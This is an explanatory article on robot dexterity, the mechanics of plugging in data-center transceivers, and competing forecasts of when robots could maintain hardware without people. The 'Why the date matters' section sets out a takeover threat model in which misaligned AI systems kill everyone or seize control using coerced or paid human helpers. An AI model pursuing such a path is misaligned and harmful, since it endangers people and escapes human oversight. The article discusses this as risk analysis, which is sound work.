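# Robot dexterity and when robots could repair hardware without humans

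## What hardware repair asks of a robot

Robot dexterity is a robot's ability to move and use objects precisely with its hands, adjusting its grip and force as it works. Hardware repair depends on dexterity, and people still do almost all of it by hand, whether they are fixing computers, spacecraft or robots. This includes repairs in data centers, which house the servers that run websites, cloud services and AI systems.

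In most data centers, monitoring software detects a failure and files a ticket, and a technician walks to the rack. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, a paper from Microsoft's research arm, wrote that repairs usually take days, or hours for urgent ones. The wait can be especially expensive in AI clusters, where one failed network link may take a large share of the machines offline and a spare for every link would cost too much and use too much power.

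### Replacing one optical transceiver

An optical transceiver is a small module that turns electrical signals into light for a fiber cable. It plugs into a port on a switch, the box that passes data between servers. One switch can hold 96 transceivers, and a rack can hold many switches, so hundreds of cables may hang in front of the port that needs attention.

When a link goes bad it may die outright, or it may "flap", working normally for a while and then losing data. Dirt on the end of a fiber is a common cause. Technicians at Microsoft usually start by reseating the transceiver: they pull it out, wait a few seconds and plug it back in. This restarts the module and can improve a corroded electrical contact, and Hong and colleagues call it surprisingly effective. If the link fails again, a technician cleans the module and the fiber. Replacement comes after that, and it goes roughly like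 this:

1. Find the fault. A link has a module at each end and a cable in between, and the errors often don't show which of them is to blame. Lenovo's *Replacing an SFP transceiver*, a set of instructions for technicians, starts with working out which port has failed and warns against removing the wrong module.
2. Reach the part. Racks can stand 52 units high, about 2.3 meters, so the port may be well above head height.
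3. Move the cables aside. Nudging a neighboring fiber can make a healthy link drop data. NVIDIA, which sells network switches as well as AI chips, tells customers not to twist, kink or pull the cables.
4. Release the latch. With the fiber unplugged, the technician grips a small pull tab on the module. Extreme Networks, another switch maker, advises holding the tab close to the module's body so that it doesn't bend, and keeping fingers off the body itself, which may be hot.
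5. Pull the module straight out, at a right angle to the panel.
6. Clean the fiber and the new module. Airborne dust particles are about as wide as the core of the fiber that carries the light. An 800-gigabit link uses eight fibers in one connector, and each needs its own inspection.
7. Insert the new module. It fits only one way round and has to go in square to the panel. NVIDIA's *Cable Installation* sets a limit of 40 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4 kg bag, above which the connector or the port may break.
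8. Test the link. A light on the port shows whether the connection works. A flapping link can pass this test and fail again a week later, so the monitoring has to continue.

None of these steps takes much strength. Much of the difficulty for a robot comes from the variety of parts. Hong and colleagues count tens of transceiver designs in large data centers. The electrical end follows a standard, but the end a technician grips differs in color, shape, material and stiffness. Manufacturers' instructions also conflict. Extreme Networks tells technicians to push the new module in by its pull tab, while NVIDIA says to use the tab on its cables only for extraction.

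People are not especially well suited to the job either. The cables sit so close together that technicians sometimes find it easier to pull a transceiver out by its cable, which NVIDIA's guidelines forbid, than to reach it with a finger. A slim metal gripper can fit into gaps too narrow for a finger, and it tolerates heat better. A prototype cleaning robot at Microsoft already inspects eight fiber cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person.

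### The parts of a robot

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy that moves itself, moves other things or positions them. Four parts matter for repair work.

The arm is a chain of rigid links with powered joints between them. Each independent way it can move is a degree of freedom, and an arm needs at least six to put its tip at any point within reach and at any angle, three for position and three for orientation. The arm provides the reach and the force for straight pulls and pushes. Attached to its end is a hand or, more often, a gripper, a simpler device that usually has two flat fingers. Sensors include cameras, force sensors in the wrist and, on some hands, tactile sensors, which measure pressure, slip or vibration where a finger touches an object. The controller is the software that turns sensor readings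 into movements.

One example is a robot that Microsoft researchers built to reseat optical transceivers, described in *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding and Planning* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It has a narrow gripper and two cameras mounted on a sliding frame, which sits in front of a switch and serves as the robot's arm. The cameras photograph the target transceiver's pull tab from two angles. Software finds the same five points on the tab in both images and triangulates their positions. It uses more photographs to build a three-dimensional map of the nearby cables.

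The controller then looks for a path through a box of 8 by 4 by 4 centimeters around the target. Its planner lets the gripper push cables aside, but not drive into them head-on or lift them. An ordinary path planner avoids every object, which could leave no path at all in a crowded rack. Before the gripper closes, its tip has to be within a millimeter of the planned spot, with only the target's own cable above it, so that it doesn't pinch a neighboring cable too. Finally, the gripper takes hold of the module, pulls it partway out and pushes it back in, which worked in 25 of 30 trials on real hardware.

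Cameras help less at the moment of contact, when the gripper may block the view and the remaining error is tiny. Tight industrial insertions can leave a gap of less than 0.1 millimeters between part and hole. *Semantics-to-Contact* (Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that uses different methods for approach and insertion. Given an instruction such as "Insert into the USB port," a vision-language model marks the port in an image. A depth camera converts the mark into a position in space, and the arm moves close. A separate controller then guides the insertion using close-up images from the wrist and readings of force and torque. It adds a small correction, learned by trial and error, to a basic motion learned by copying human demonstrations. During training, a person can take over when the robot gets stuck or does something unsafe.

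### Scripted, teleoperated and autonomous robots

A scripted robot replays a fixed series of motions. This works well on an assembly line, where a fixture holds every part in the same place. But in a rack, the cables shift whenever somebody touches one, so a path that was safe yesterday may hit a fiber today.

In teleoperation, a person steers the machine from a distance and supplies the judgment. ISO classifies a remotely steered arm as a "robotic device" rather than a full robot. The distinction matters for claims about robots replacing people, because a hall can be empty while someone in another building still does the work.

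An autonomous robot uses what it senses at the time to carry out its task without human intervention. Autonomy comes in degrees and doesn't require a learned controller. The reseating robot uses neural networks to interpret its images. Its planner follows rules that engineers wrote, but the robot counts as autonomous because it measures where the cables are and plans around them. Many systems mix autonomy with other modes. Microsoft's cleaning robot, for example, works alone until it cannot confirm that a fiber is clean, then calls for a person.

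### Three milestones

Forecasts of when robots will "repair hardware without humans" differ partly because people are dating different events. Three are worth keeping apart.

The most modest form of robot repair is a named repair under human supervision, such as reseating a transceiver while a person watches and can step in. Hong and colleagues classify repair automation with a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. At Level 0 technicians do everything by hand, and at Level 1 they use automated tools. At Level 2 robots do particular tasks under supervision or by teleoperation, and at Level 3 they complete whole jobs with limited supervision. At Level 4 robots do every repair in the data center without supervision. The Microsoft group placed its own robots between Levels 2 and 3 in 2024.

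An unattended site is a facility where repairs happen with nobody present, though parts and new robots still come from outside. This is slightly stricter than Level 4, which allows people on the premises as long as they don't need to enter the halls. Hong and colleagues thought a fully self-maintaining data center was many years away, but expected Levels 3 and 4 to be easier to reach once Level 2 works.

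Self-sufficient AI would require far more than repair. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defined it in January 2026 as a population of AI systems, together with its physical infrastructure, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, construct buildings and keep power plants running, as well as repair whatever wore out. The definition covers what machines actually do, not only what they could do, so the milestone might not have been reached if AI could run the power grid but people still did the physical work there.

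The tape library, an old piece of data center equipment, shows that a robot can do its own task alone while the site still needs a person for repairs. Inside the library's cabinet, a robot has long fetched tape cartridges and loaded them into drives with nobody standing by. When the robot itself fails, Oracle's *Replace the Robot Module* instructs a person to lift a new one out of its carton, slide it into the cabinet, tighten the thumbscrews and reconnect the cables.

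Repair robots need to be more reliable when no one is nearby to help. In the Microsoft trials, the robot failed in five of thirty attempts, which is tolerable if a technician is nearby. At an unattended site, each failure would leave a link down. A second attempt may not help, since most of the failures came at the edge of the switch, where the cables bunch together. Smaller limitations also matter. The repair robots Meta is testing still work under supervision, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, and people have to open doors for them, according to the technology news site tbreak.

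If robots could do all of this, including replacing a broken robot, the site could run with nobody present. It could still stop running some time after the last delivery, because its spare transceivers, chips and motors come from factories that people operate, and those factories buy from mines and chemical plants that people also operate.

A later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, measures progress toward working without people by how much output a sector of the economy would lose if nobody could work in it. For every major sector, that loss has always been 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase what a farmer can grow, but they would produce nothing without people. The post uses "adequacy" for the point when the loss first falls below 100%, because machines can just barely keep producing on their own. So a robot can be very valuable to a repair crew without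 bringing the crew's employer any closer to doing without people.

### Why the date matters

Some researchers worry that AI systems with goals at odds with ours could one day try to kill everyone. Cotra points out that such systems would first have to become self-sufficient, or they would shut down once no people were left to maintain their hardware. The date at which machines can maintain and rebuild their own hardware is therefore a rough earliest date for that disaster, at least if the AI systems plan ahead.

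It gives much less protection against other outcomes. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly seize control while people still did key physical jobs for them, under pressure or for pay, and warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. So the number of people AI systems still need also matters. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that today's systems need tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough.

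Cotra expects capable repair robots in about ten years or less, and thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks machines able to replace human hands are decades away, and his median estimate for self-sufficient AI is 50 years. Hong and colleagues want to change the hardware so that simpler robots can service it.

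## Why handling small parts is hard for machines

These views differ partly because the difficulty of fine handwork is hard to judge. The difficulty starts when two hard parts touch, because a small position error can then produce a large force, and friction determines whether the parts slide or stick. This is easy to overlook because plugging in a connector looks trivial when a person does it, and factory robots have done versions of it for decades.

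### Force, friction and small errors

A robot driving around a building can tolerate small position errors. If it rolls down a two-meter aisle 10 cm off its planned line, it still gets through and can correct its course at the next sensor reading. *OV-PEAR* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that navigation relies mainly on understanding the scene and planning a path, whereas assembly requires the exact position, angle and shape of one object. At a network switch, a 10 cm error would put the gripper about six ports away from the right one.

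Much smaller errors matter once the parts touch. A stiff arm pressing on a stiff part behaves roughly like a strong spring, so the force equals the stiffness times the distance the arm is commanded to move past the point of contact. If the stiffness is 100 newtons per millimeter, a 0.4 mm overshoot produces 40 newtons, which is NVIDIA's limit for plugging in its cables. If the gripper sits on a soft mount of 2 newtons per millimeter, the same error produces only 0.8 newtons.

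Friction keeps two touching surfaces from sliding until the sideways force exceeds the friction coefficient, µ, times the force pressing them together. For the metal parts here, µ might be about 0.3. In his MIT lecture notes, *Rigid Part Mating*, Daniel Whitney (2004) draws this limit as a cone around the line perpendicular to the surface. With µ at 0.3, the sides of the cone lean about 17 degrees from that line. A push inside the cone causes no sliding, however hard it is. Friction also tends to drop once sliding begins, so a part can stick while the force builds up and then jump past the intended spot.

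The robot also needs friction to hold the part. The industry standard for the SFP+, a common type of optical transceiver, allows an insertion force of up to 18 newtons (SNIA, *SFF-8432 Specification for SFP+ Module and Cage*, 2018). With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a two-fingered gripper that relies on friction alone would have to squeeze with at least 30 newtons to apply that force without slipping. If the module slips, the robot no longer has an exact position for it.

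### Inserting a connector

Engineers usually study insertion as a peg going into a hole. Whitney published the geometric and force conditions for inserting rigid parts in 1982, and they still explain most failures.

The peg first meets the chamfer, a sloped edge around the mouth of the hole that steers the tip inward. The sideways error has to be smaller than the chamfer's reach, or the peg lands on the flat face and stops. *Designing and Validating a Self-Aligning Tool Changer for Modular Reconfigurable Manipulation Robots* (2026) reports a hand test in which a socket with a 7 mm wide chamfer tolerated sideways errors of up to 7 mm. As the peg leaves the slope and enters the hole, the contact force abruptly changes direction. Hennessey (1982) found in the thesis *Compliant Part Mating and Minimum Energy Chamfer Design* that the insertion force can jump substantially at this point.

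Inside the hole, the difficulty depends on the clearance, which is the hole's width minus the peg's. SNIA gives an SFP+ module a nominal width of 13.55 mm and its opening 14.00 mm, so the clearance is 0.45 mm, or a little over 0.2 mm on each side. The widest module the standard allows has only 0.05 mm on each side in the narrowest opening. Real modules also have a tapered front, which makes them easier to insert, and metal springs that press against the opening.

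A tilted peg touches one wall and then, farther in, the opposite wall as well. For small angles in radians, this happens when

depth × tilt = clearance.

If we ignore the springs and taper, a transceiver tilted by 1 degree would touch both sides of its slot about 26 mm in. The module goes in about 47 mm, so its tilt has to drop to roughly half a degree before it can seat. Once the module touches both walls, insertion can also fail in one of two ways.

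**Wedging** happens when the two contact points squeeze the part between them so that friction holds it against any push. Under Whitney's condition, wedging can happen if the part touches both walls while tilted more than c/µ, where c is the clearance ratio, the clearance divided by the width of the hole. For the transceiver, c is about 0.032, so with µ at 0.3 the critical tilt is about 6 degrees, which a competent robot should rarely reach. For a tighter fit with c at 0.005, the critical tilt is only about 1 degree.

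**Jamming** happens when the push is in the wrong direction. Too much of the force presses the part sideways or twists it, and friction cancels the rest. Changing the direction of the push can free it. In Whitney's analysis, the part jams if the sideways force exceeds the push divided by the coefficient of friction, µ. The part can also take more twist the deeper it is, so it jams most easily at the start of the insertion.

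Removal has similar problems. In *Jamming problems and the effects of compliance in dual peg-hole disassembly*, Goli, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that parts with two pins, such as electric plugs, can jam on the way out. Even in a two-dimensional model, the pins and holes can touch in 13 ways. Jamming matters for reseating, which starts with pulling the part out. Under SNIA's standard, an unlatched transceiver should come out with at most 12.5 newtons of force, while the latch must hold against at least 90. If a robot pulls with 30 newtons and nothing moves, the latch is probably still closed or the module has jammed, and the robot should not pull harder.

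### How compliance helps

Compliance is flexibility in a robot's joints or control that lets a part shift into place instead of jamming. An ordinary springy wrist is only a partial solution because it bends well above the part. A sideways force at the tip therefore tilts the part, and tilt causes wedging.

In the mid-1970s, engineers at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts invented the remote center compliance, a mount that fits between a robot's wrist and its gripper. Its linkage makes the part move as if it were supported at its tip. A sideways force at the tip shifts the part without tilting it, and a twist turns it without shifting it. Whitney measured barely any insertion force after the chamfer when the support point was in the right place. The device has no sensors, motors or software, and industry was using it extensively by 1982, according to Hennessey.

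A controller can produce similar behavior by measuring forces and moving the arm in response, but heavy arms respond slowly. In Whitney's example, a part crosses a chamfer at about 25 cm per second with an error of 1.3 mm. Correcting this error would require a mechanism that can follow motions of up to 50 cycles per second, which no arm with a practical reach could do. Whitney also estimated that swinging a human arm and hand takes about 85 times as much torque as moving the hand alone through the same angle in the same time, which is why people make fine corrections with their fingers and wrists.

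Robots can copy this arrangement by carrying a small, fast mechanism on the end of a large arm. *A Unified Control Architecture for Macro-Micro Manipulation* (2026) describes one such system, which put a 16 mm peg into a 16.8 mm hole in 6.56 seconds on average. Two alternative controllers took 19.35 and 29.77 seconds.

However, a soft mount makes the part's exact position less certain and the force readings weaker. It also doesn't help if the tip misses the chamfer.

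### An illustrative error budget

Whether the tip lands on the chamfer depends on several errors at once. Suppose the camera locates the socket to within 0.5 mm, the arm moves to within 0.1 mm of its target, and the part sits within 0.5 mm of its expected place in the gripper. If these errors are independent, their squares add:

√(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.7 mm

If all three errors pointed the same way, the total would be 1.1 mm. The arm contributes almost nothing to the combined error, which would still be about 0.7 mm with a perfect arm, so buying a more precise one wouldn't fix this robot.

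Makers of server connectors publish a figure called gatherability, the largest sideways offset at which the two halves still guide each other together. Molex's *Gemini Mezz Connectors*, a preliminary datasheet from 2026, lists 0.60 mm in both directions. An older design in Molex's *Mirror Mezz 15x11 OCP Connectors* allows 1.00 mm in one direction and 1.20 mm in the other. The tiny connectors that join circuit boards inside phones typically allow about 0.2 mm and 1.5 degrees of misalignment, according to Shen, Wang and Wu (2026) in *MCFR*.

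A tolerance slightly larger than 0.7 mm isn't enough for reliable work, because 0.7 mm is a typical error and many errors will be larger. The table treats the error in each sideways direction as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 mm, and ignores tilt.

| Connector | Sideways tolerance | Attempts that start within tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone board-to-board | 0.2 mm | about 5% |
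| Gemini Mezz | 0.60 mm | about 36% |
| Mirror Mezz | 1.00 by 1.20 mm | about 76% |

So even with the connector that tolerates the most misalignment, this robot would miss about one time in four if it made no corrections. Some connectors also need a lot of force. The largest Gemini has 185 pairs of signal contacts, and each pair takes an average of 1.4 newtons, so the robot has to apply about 260 newtons, roughly the weight of 26 kg, without pushing the boards out of line.

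One remedy is to measure again after the grasp. In Shen and colleagues' system, a person first guides the robot through one successful insertion, and a fixed camera photographs the connector in the gripper. On later attempts, the robot brings each new connector to the same camera, compares the two images and corrects for the difference. This helps because an arm returns to a familiar position more accurately (about 0.03 mm) than it reaches a new one (about 0.1 mm). The method succeeded in 99.25% of 400 insertions across eight types of connector. But the sockets were in a fixed test stand, and Shen and colleagues leave connectors the system has never seen to future work.

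The other remedy is to let compliance absorb the error. Tang and colleagues deliberately misplaced a USB plug before a compliant insertion. Every attempt worked with errors of up to 3 mm and 1 degree, far more than the plug's clearance. With errors of 3 to 5 mm and 1 to 3 degrees, 73% worked, and beyond 5 mm or 3 degrees none did.

The complete task, in which the robot had to find, pick up and insert the plugs itself, was harder. The robot grasped 299 of 300 plugs but fully assembled only 252, or 84%, so most failures came after the grasp, during contact. The success rate was 95% for network plugs but 71% for an industrial connector with many pins, which is especially sensitive to tilt. Tang and colleagues attribute most of the insertion failures to connectors shifting in the gripper, errors in the socket's angle, jamming and small calibration errors.

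### Cables, hidden parts and cramped spaces

Six numbers describe a rigid part's position and orientation, but a cable can bend anywhere along its length, so no short list of numbers describes it. Moving one end doesn't determine where the rest will go. A stiff cable also pulls on the connector at its end, which adds the sideways force and twist that cause jamming.

Some carmakers' guidelines prohibit grabbing the cable because it can damage the wires, according to *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026). Under these guidelines, the robot has to find and hold the connector body instead, which may be small and partly buried.

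Factories handle flexible parts by holding them still, but the cables in front of a network switch are not clamped. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) describes an assembly machine that clamps a ribbon cable under a guide and lines up the metal tips of its wires with the entrance of a plastic housing. The machine then rocks the housing 26.4 degrees to each side while feeding the cable forward, and a final push locks the tips in place.

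A bad camera angle, like a gripper in the way, can leave some of a part out of view. Tang and colleagues built a system that makes a 3D model of an unfamiliar part from camera images. In 3 of 50 trials, the model was unusable because the camera had pointed almost straight down and missed the sides. On an open workbench the robot can move the camera and look again, but deep inside a server it may have only one view.

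Tight spaces also limit the arm. An arm with six degrees of freedom has only a few postures that reach a part at the right angle, and the elbow may hit a neighboring server in all of them. The gripper's fingers also need room to open. Even compliance becomes riskier, because a part or gripper that gives way sideways can press on a live fiber.

### Why simulators reproduce contact poorly

A simulator, a program that calculates how objects would move, lets a controller practice millions of times without damaging hardware, and this works well for some tasks. *The Developments and Challenges towards Dexterous and Embodied Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated collection of 1.32 million grasps of 5,355 objects. But the survey also finds that simulators model friction inaccurately and do not handle flexible objects well, even with a lot of computing power.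 The resulting difference between simulated and real behavior is often called the simulation gap.

Insertion is especially sensitive to friction. In the tight fit from earlier, with a clearance ratio of 0.005, the part can wedge if it tilts more than 1.4 degrees when the friction coefficient µ is 0.2, but only 0.7 degrees is enough when µ is 0.4. If the simulator uses 0.2 and the real parts have 0.4, a controller that learned to work with a 1-degree tilt could succeed every time in simulation and then get stuck on the real connector. Friction also changes with dirt, wear and material, so measuring it once isn't a complete fix.

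Parts that stick are hard to simulate. The friction force has a definite value when a surface slides, but when it sticks, the force can take any value inside Whitney's cone, and a model of perfectly rigid parts may not contain enough information to determine which. The actual force depends on how the parts deform and how they came into contact, so simulators have to approximate it. Simulators also advance in small time steps, while real contact forces can change almost instantly, as they do at the edge of a chamfer.

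### What human hands feel

People do this kind of work while barely looking at the point of contact, and touch is a large part of the reason. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light mechanical contact, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. These numbers go back to work by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, summarizes. The receptors differ in how large an area they cover and in whether they keep responding to steady pressure or mainly to changes. The main types of nerve ending are:

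- Merkel cell complexes, which respond to gentle indentation and help people feel shape and texture.
- Meissner corpuscles, which pick up the faint vibrations when an object starts to slip.
- Pacinian corpuscles, which lie deeper and detect vibrations from farther away.
- Ruffini endings, which respond when the skin stretches.

Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and tension, so people can also feel how hard they are pushing. When inserting a part, people can use this combination to detect much of what a camera misses, such as whether the part has touched the edge, is slipping in their grip or is meeting too much resistance. Brooks thinks that to do comparable work, robots will need better touch sensing than any lab has built.

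Johansson's lab filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed, the task took about four times as long, even though she could still see and could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. She failed several times to pick a match out of the box, gave up on one that had fallen on the table, and fumbled to turn the match the right way round once she had it.

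The film shows only one person, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. She did light the match, so vision and the remaining senses were enough to do the task slowly and clumsily, at least for someone who had spent a lifetime learning it with touch. A repair robot that took four times as long as a technician might still be useful, especially at night or at a remote site. Fumbling is more worrying than slowness, because every failed grasp in a crowded rack could disturb a working link.

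### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox and often apply it to hands, although the original sentence doesn't mention them.

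Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has shaped our senses and movements for something like a billion years, so perceiving and moving feel easy even though they are very difficult. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, we find it hard because we are new to it, not because it is especially difficult.

The evolutionary age of a skill is a fairly poor guide to how hard it is to automate, because older skills haven't consistently taken longer. Animals had eyes hundreds of millions of years before primates had grasping hands, and the oldest known stone tools are only about 3.3 million years old. Yet computers learned to label images long before robots could handle objects with anything like human skill, and driverless taxis now find their way through cities. Language evolved recently, but computers were bad at it for decades.

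The supply of training data seems to explain these cases better. People had already stored enormous amounts of text and pictures when learning systems became able to use them, but nobody has a comparable archive of touch. Brooks makes this point in arguing that dexterity will take much longer. The choice of examples also probably makes the paradox look stronger than it is. People remember that checkers was easy for computers and walking was hard, but rarely mention the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

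Evolution helps explain why people underestimate handwork. A technician reseating a transceiver has soft fingertips, light fingers and thousands of touch receptors, and rarely has to think about any of them. But we can't use evolution to estimate how long machines will take to catch up, because engineers don't have to follow the same route. The phone-connector robot reached 99.25% with a suction gripper and cameras, although the socket was in a known place and the robot had a clear view of the part.

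## The view that repair robots are about ten years away or less

Cotra bases her forecast mainly on how fast AI is improving. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 5, 2026), she wrote that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and would more likely than not arrive within ten. In her debate with Lee later that year, she repeated the ten-year forecast and added that it "very well could happen sooner."

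Cotra doesn't give a separate date for repair robots. But leaving aside a more exotic route described below, self-sufficient AI would depend on them, so anyone who accepts her odds for early 2036 should think capable repair robots are at least about as likely by then. Robots could also be repairing data centers in 2036 without AI being self-sufficient, for example if quartz mines still needed human workers.

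### From robot bodies to useful work

When Lee said in the debate that humanoid robots were nowhere near good enough, Cotra replied that companies were already making thousands or tens of thousands of them. She agrees that these robots are not very useful yet, but suspects that the main problem is "bad brains", meaning the controller, rather than "bad bodies". She believes the same was true of self-driving cars.

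If Cotra is right, progress could spread quickly. A company can copy a better controller to every compatible robot it has sold, but it has to build and fit better hands one at a time. But she says the robots' bodies may also fall short, for example because their thumbs aren't dexterous enough or they get too little feedback from touch.

She thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If manufacturers built 10,000 suitable robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would have built about 1.3 million after seven years and 10 million after ten. Some would wear out, but about half of all the robots ever built would be less than a year old. Cotra asked Lee whether such a trend, once clear, would be as trustworthy as the trends for solar panels and batteries. They disagree about whether it has started because they disagree about whether today's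 humanoids count.

The next step is to give the robots a broad range of skills. Cotra compares this to the development of language models. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with methods built for those tasks alone. Later, AI companies trained models on a very wide range of text, and coding, conversation, essay writing and history questions became possible at around the same time. She expects physical work to follow a similar path, from factory robots that do one job, through self-driving cars, to general-purpose robots. Companies have begun training robots by imitation and by trial and error.

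This matters for repair because the work has many rare cases. A robot with a separate program for each transceiver design would need dozens of programs for that one part, and it still couldn't handle an unfamiliar cable clip. Cotra suggests that companies could train robots on the tasks where automation pays best, or that the AI could become competent enough to read the manual, do a new job badly at first and improve through practice. Practicing in a live rack could break working links, so it would be safer to use a spare switch.

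Cotra acknowledges that AI agents still lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. A robot that looks after a building for a year would need both.

Finally, Cotra argues that companies would have a financial incentive to use such robots. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them, can supply, so automation that helped build and run more factories would be very profitable. Lee doubts that workers' routine tasks are what limits chip production. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the many suppliers further upstream, where the profit from automating any one job may be small. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do much of that work, so nobody would need to design a special machine for each job.

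She also thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will probably delay widespread use of the technology in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years after the abilities exist. Chip and AI companies face fewer rules than consumer businesses and like new technology, and an AI company can buy or build its own suppliers if the existing ones are slow to automate. On this reasoning, an early-2036 date requires the abilities by about 2034.

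### How faster AI research could bring robots forward

Cotra also expects AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. In an October 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely on a computer. Such systems could use human labor to build robots for themselves. Within perhaps a year or two, they might be running and repairing chip factories and gathering the raw materials, though she was very unsure how hard that would be.

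In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out the path in more detail:

1. In the next couple of years, AI reaches the point where it could just barely keep AI research going without people.
2. After roughly another two years, removing the AI would slow that research more than removing the people. AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.
3. Within another year, human involvement would only slow the research down.
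4. The resulting systems could learn new skills, including how to control robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. After that, the job would mainly be to put AI in enough places and build enough robots.

The first three steps would take about five years, until around 2031. The fourth matters most for repair because recordings of touch are so scarce. Suppose a controller needs 10,000 hours of recorded handwork to learn a family of repairs. If a better system needed only 100 hours, one technician could record them in two and a half working weeks. But this is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet.

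There is now some evidence for the research speed-up itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Over eleven weeks, investigators reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main measurement behind the estimate, a 1.9-fold increase in the growth of Anthropic's score on a general capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

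METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR employs Cotra, so its assessment isn't a fully independent check on her view. But her colleagues did the investigation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that they hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. After reading their report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in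 its own safety policy.

METR's estimate is about AI models' performance on well-specified tasks, so we can't use it to judge how much faster robotics is moving. AI could plausibly shorten the parts of robot development that happen mostly on computers, such as designing a hand, writing the control software and working out how to train it. Building a factory still involves pouring concrete and waiting for machine tools. Wear tests also take time, because running a hundred robots at once for a month won't necessarily reveal a gear that cracks in its second year.

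The table uses invented durations to show how much this matters. It assumes that the steps happen one after another and that faster research shortens only design and training.

| Step | Normal pace | Research 2 times faster | Research 10 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 2 years | 1 year | 0.2 years |
| Training | 3 years | 1.5 years | 0.3 years |
| Wear tests | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
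| Factory construction | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Total | 9 years | 6.5 years | 4.5 years |

In this example, testing and building would take four years even if research were instant. Four years isn't a real lower limit, because companies can overlap the steps and find some failures sooner by stressing parts harder than normal. But a tenfold research speed-up only halves the total. The ten-year view therefore also depends on factories expanding quickly, or on AI good enough to get useful work out of robots that companies are already making.

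### A route that doesn't need robots

Cotra thinks AI might also become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. In the debate, she imagined superintelligent systems in a data center directing people and robots in biology labs until they produced small, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. In her essay, she suggests that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

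Such machines would replace broken hardware by growing more of it, so nobody would need to build a robot that can plug in a transceiver. Bacteria show that self-copying machines of this size are possible, but not that such machines could run an AI system or that anyone could design them soon. Lee thinks this new approach might take decades to develop. Cotra finds it hard to give the approach a very low probability, because she thinks AI far more intelligent than people might discover radically new technology quickly. Including this possibility makes her overall forecast harder to test, since slow progress in robotics would be evidence against only part of it.

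### A roboticist's forecast

Sergey Levine gives a similar date for a different milestone, a robot that could run a household entirely on its own. Levine is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which makes robot foundation models (broadly trained controllers that could in principle run any robot). In September 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that five years was "a good median" for reaching that milestone, which points to 2030.

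The milestone in Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* is demanding. The owner would tell the robot once when to have dinner ready and which day to do the laundry, and it would carry on for six months or a year. It would have to keep learning, handle unusual situations and fix its own mistakes. Levine first estimated "single-digit" years, then said five when Patel pressed for a number. He thought the remaining problems needed a new combination of known ideas, and that the date depended partly on luck.

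Patel suggested that a robot able to run a house could do most blue-collar work. Levine, more cautiously, expected robots to take on wider jobs gradually and people and robots to work better together than either would alone. He declined to estimate what share of physical labor robots could do in five years, so his forecast can't be read as a date for unattended data centers. A robot can be off by a centimeter when folding a towel, but not when plugging in a fiber connector. Like a household robot, though, a repair robot at an unattended site would need to work for months without help.

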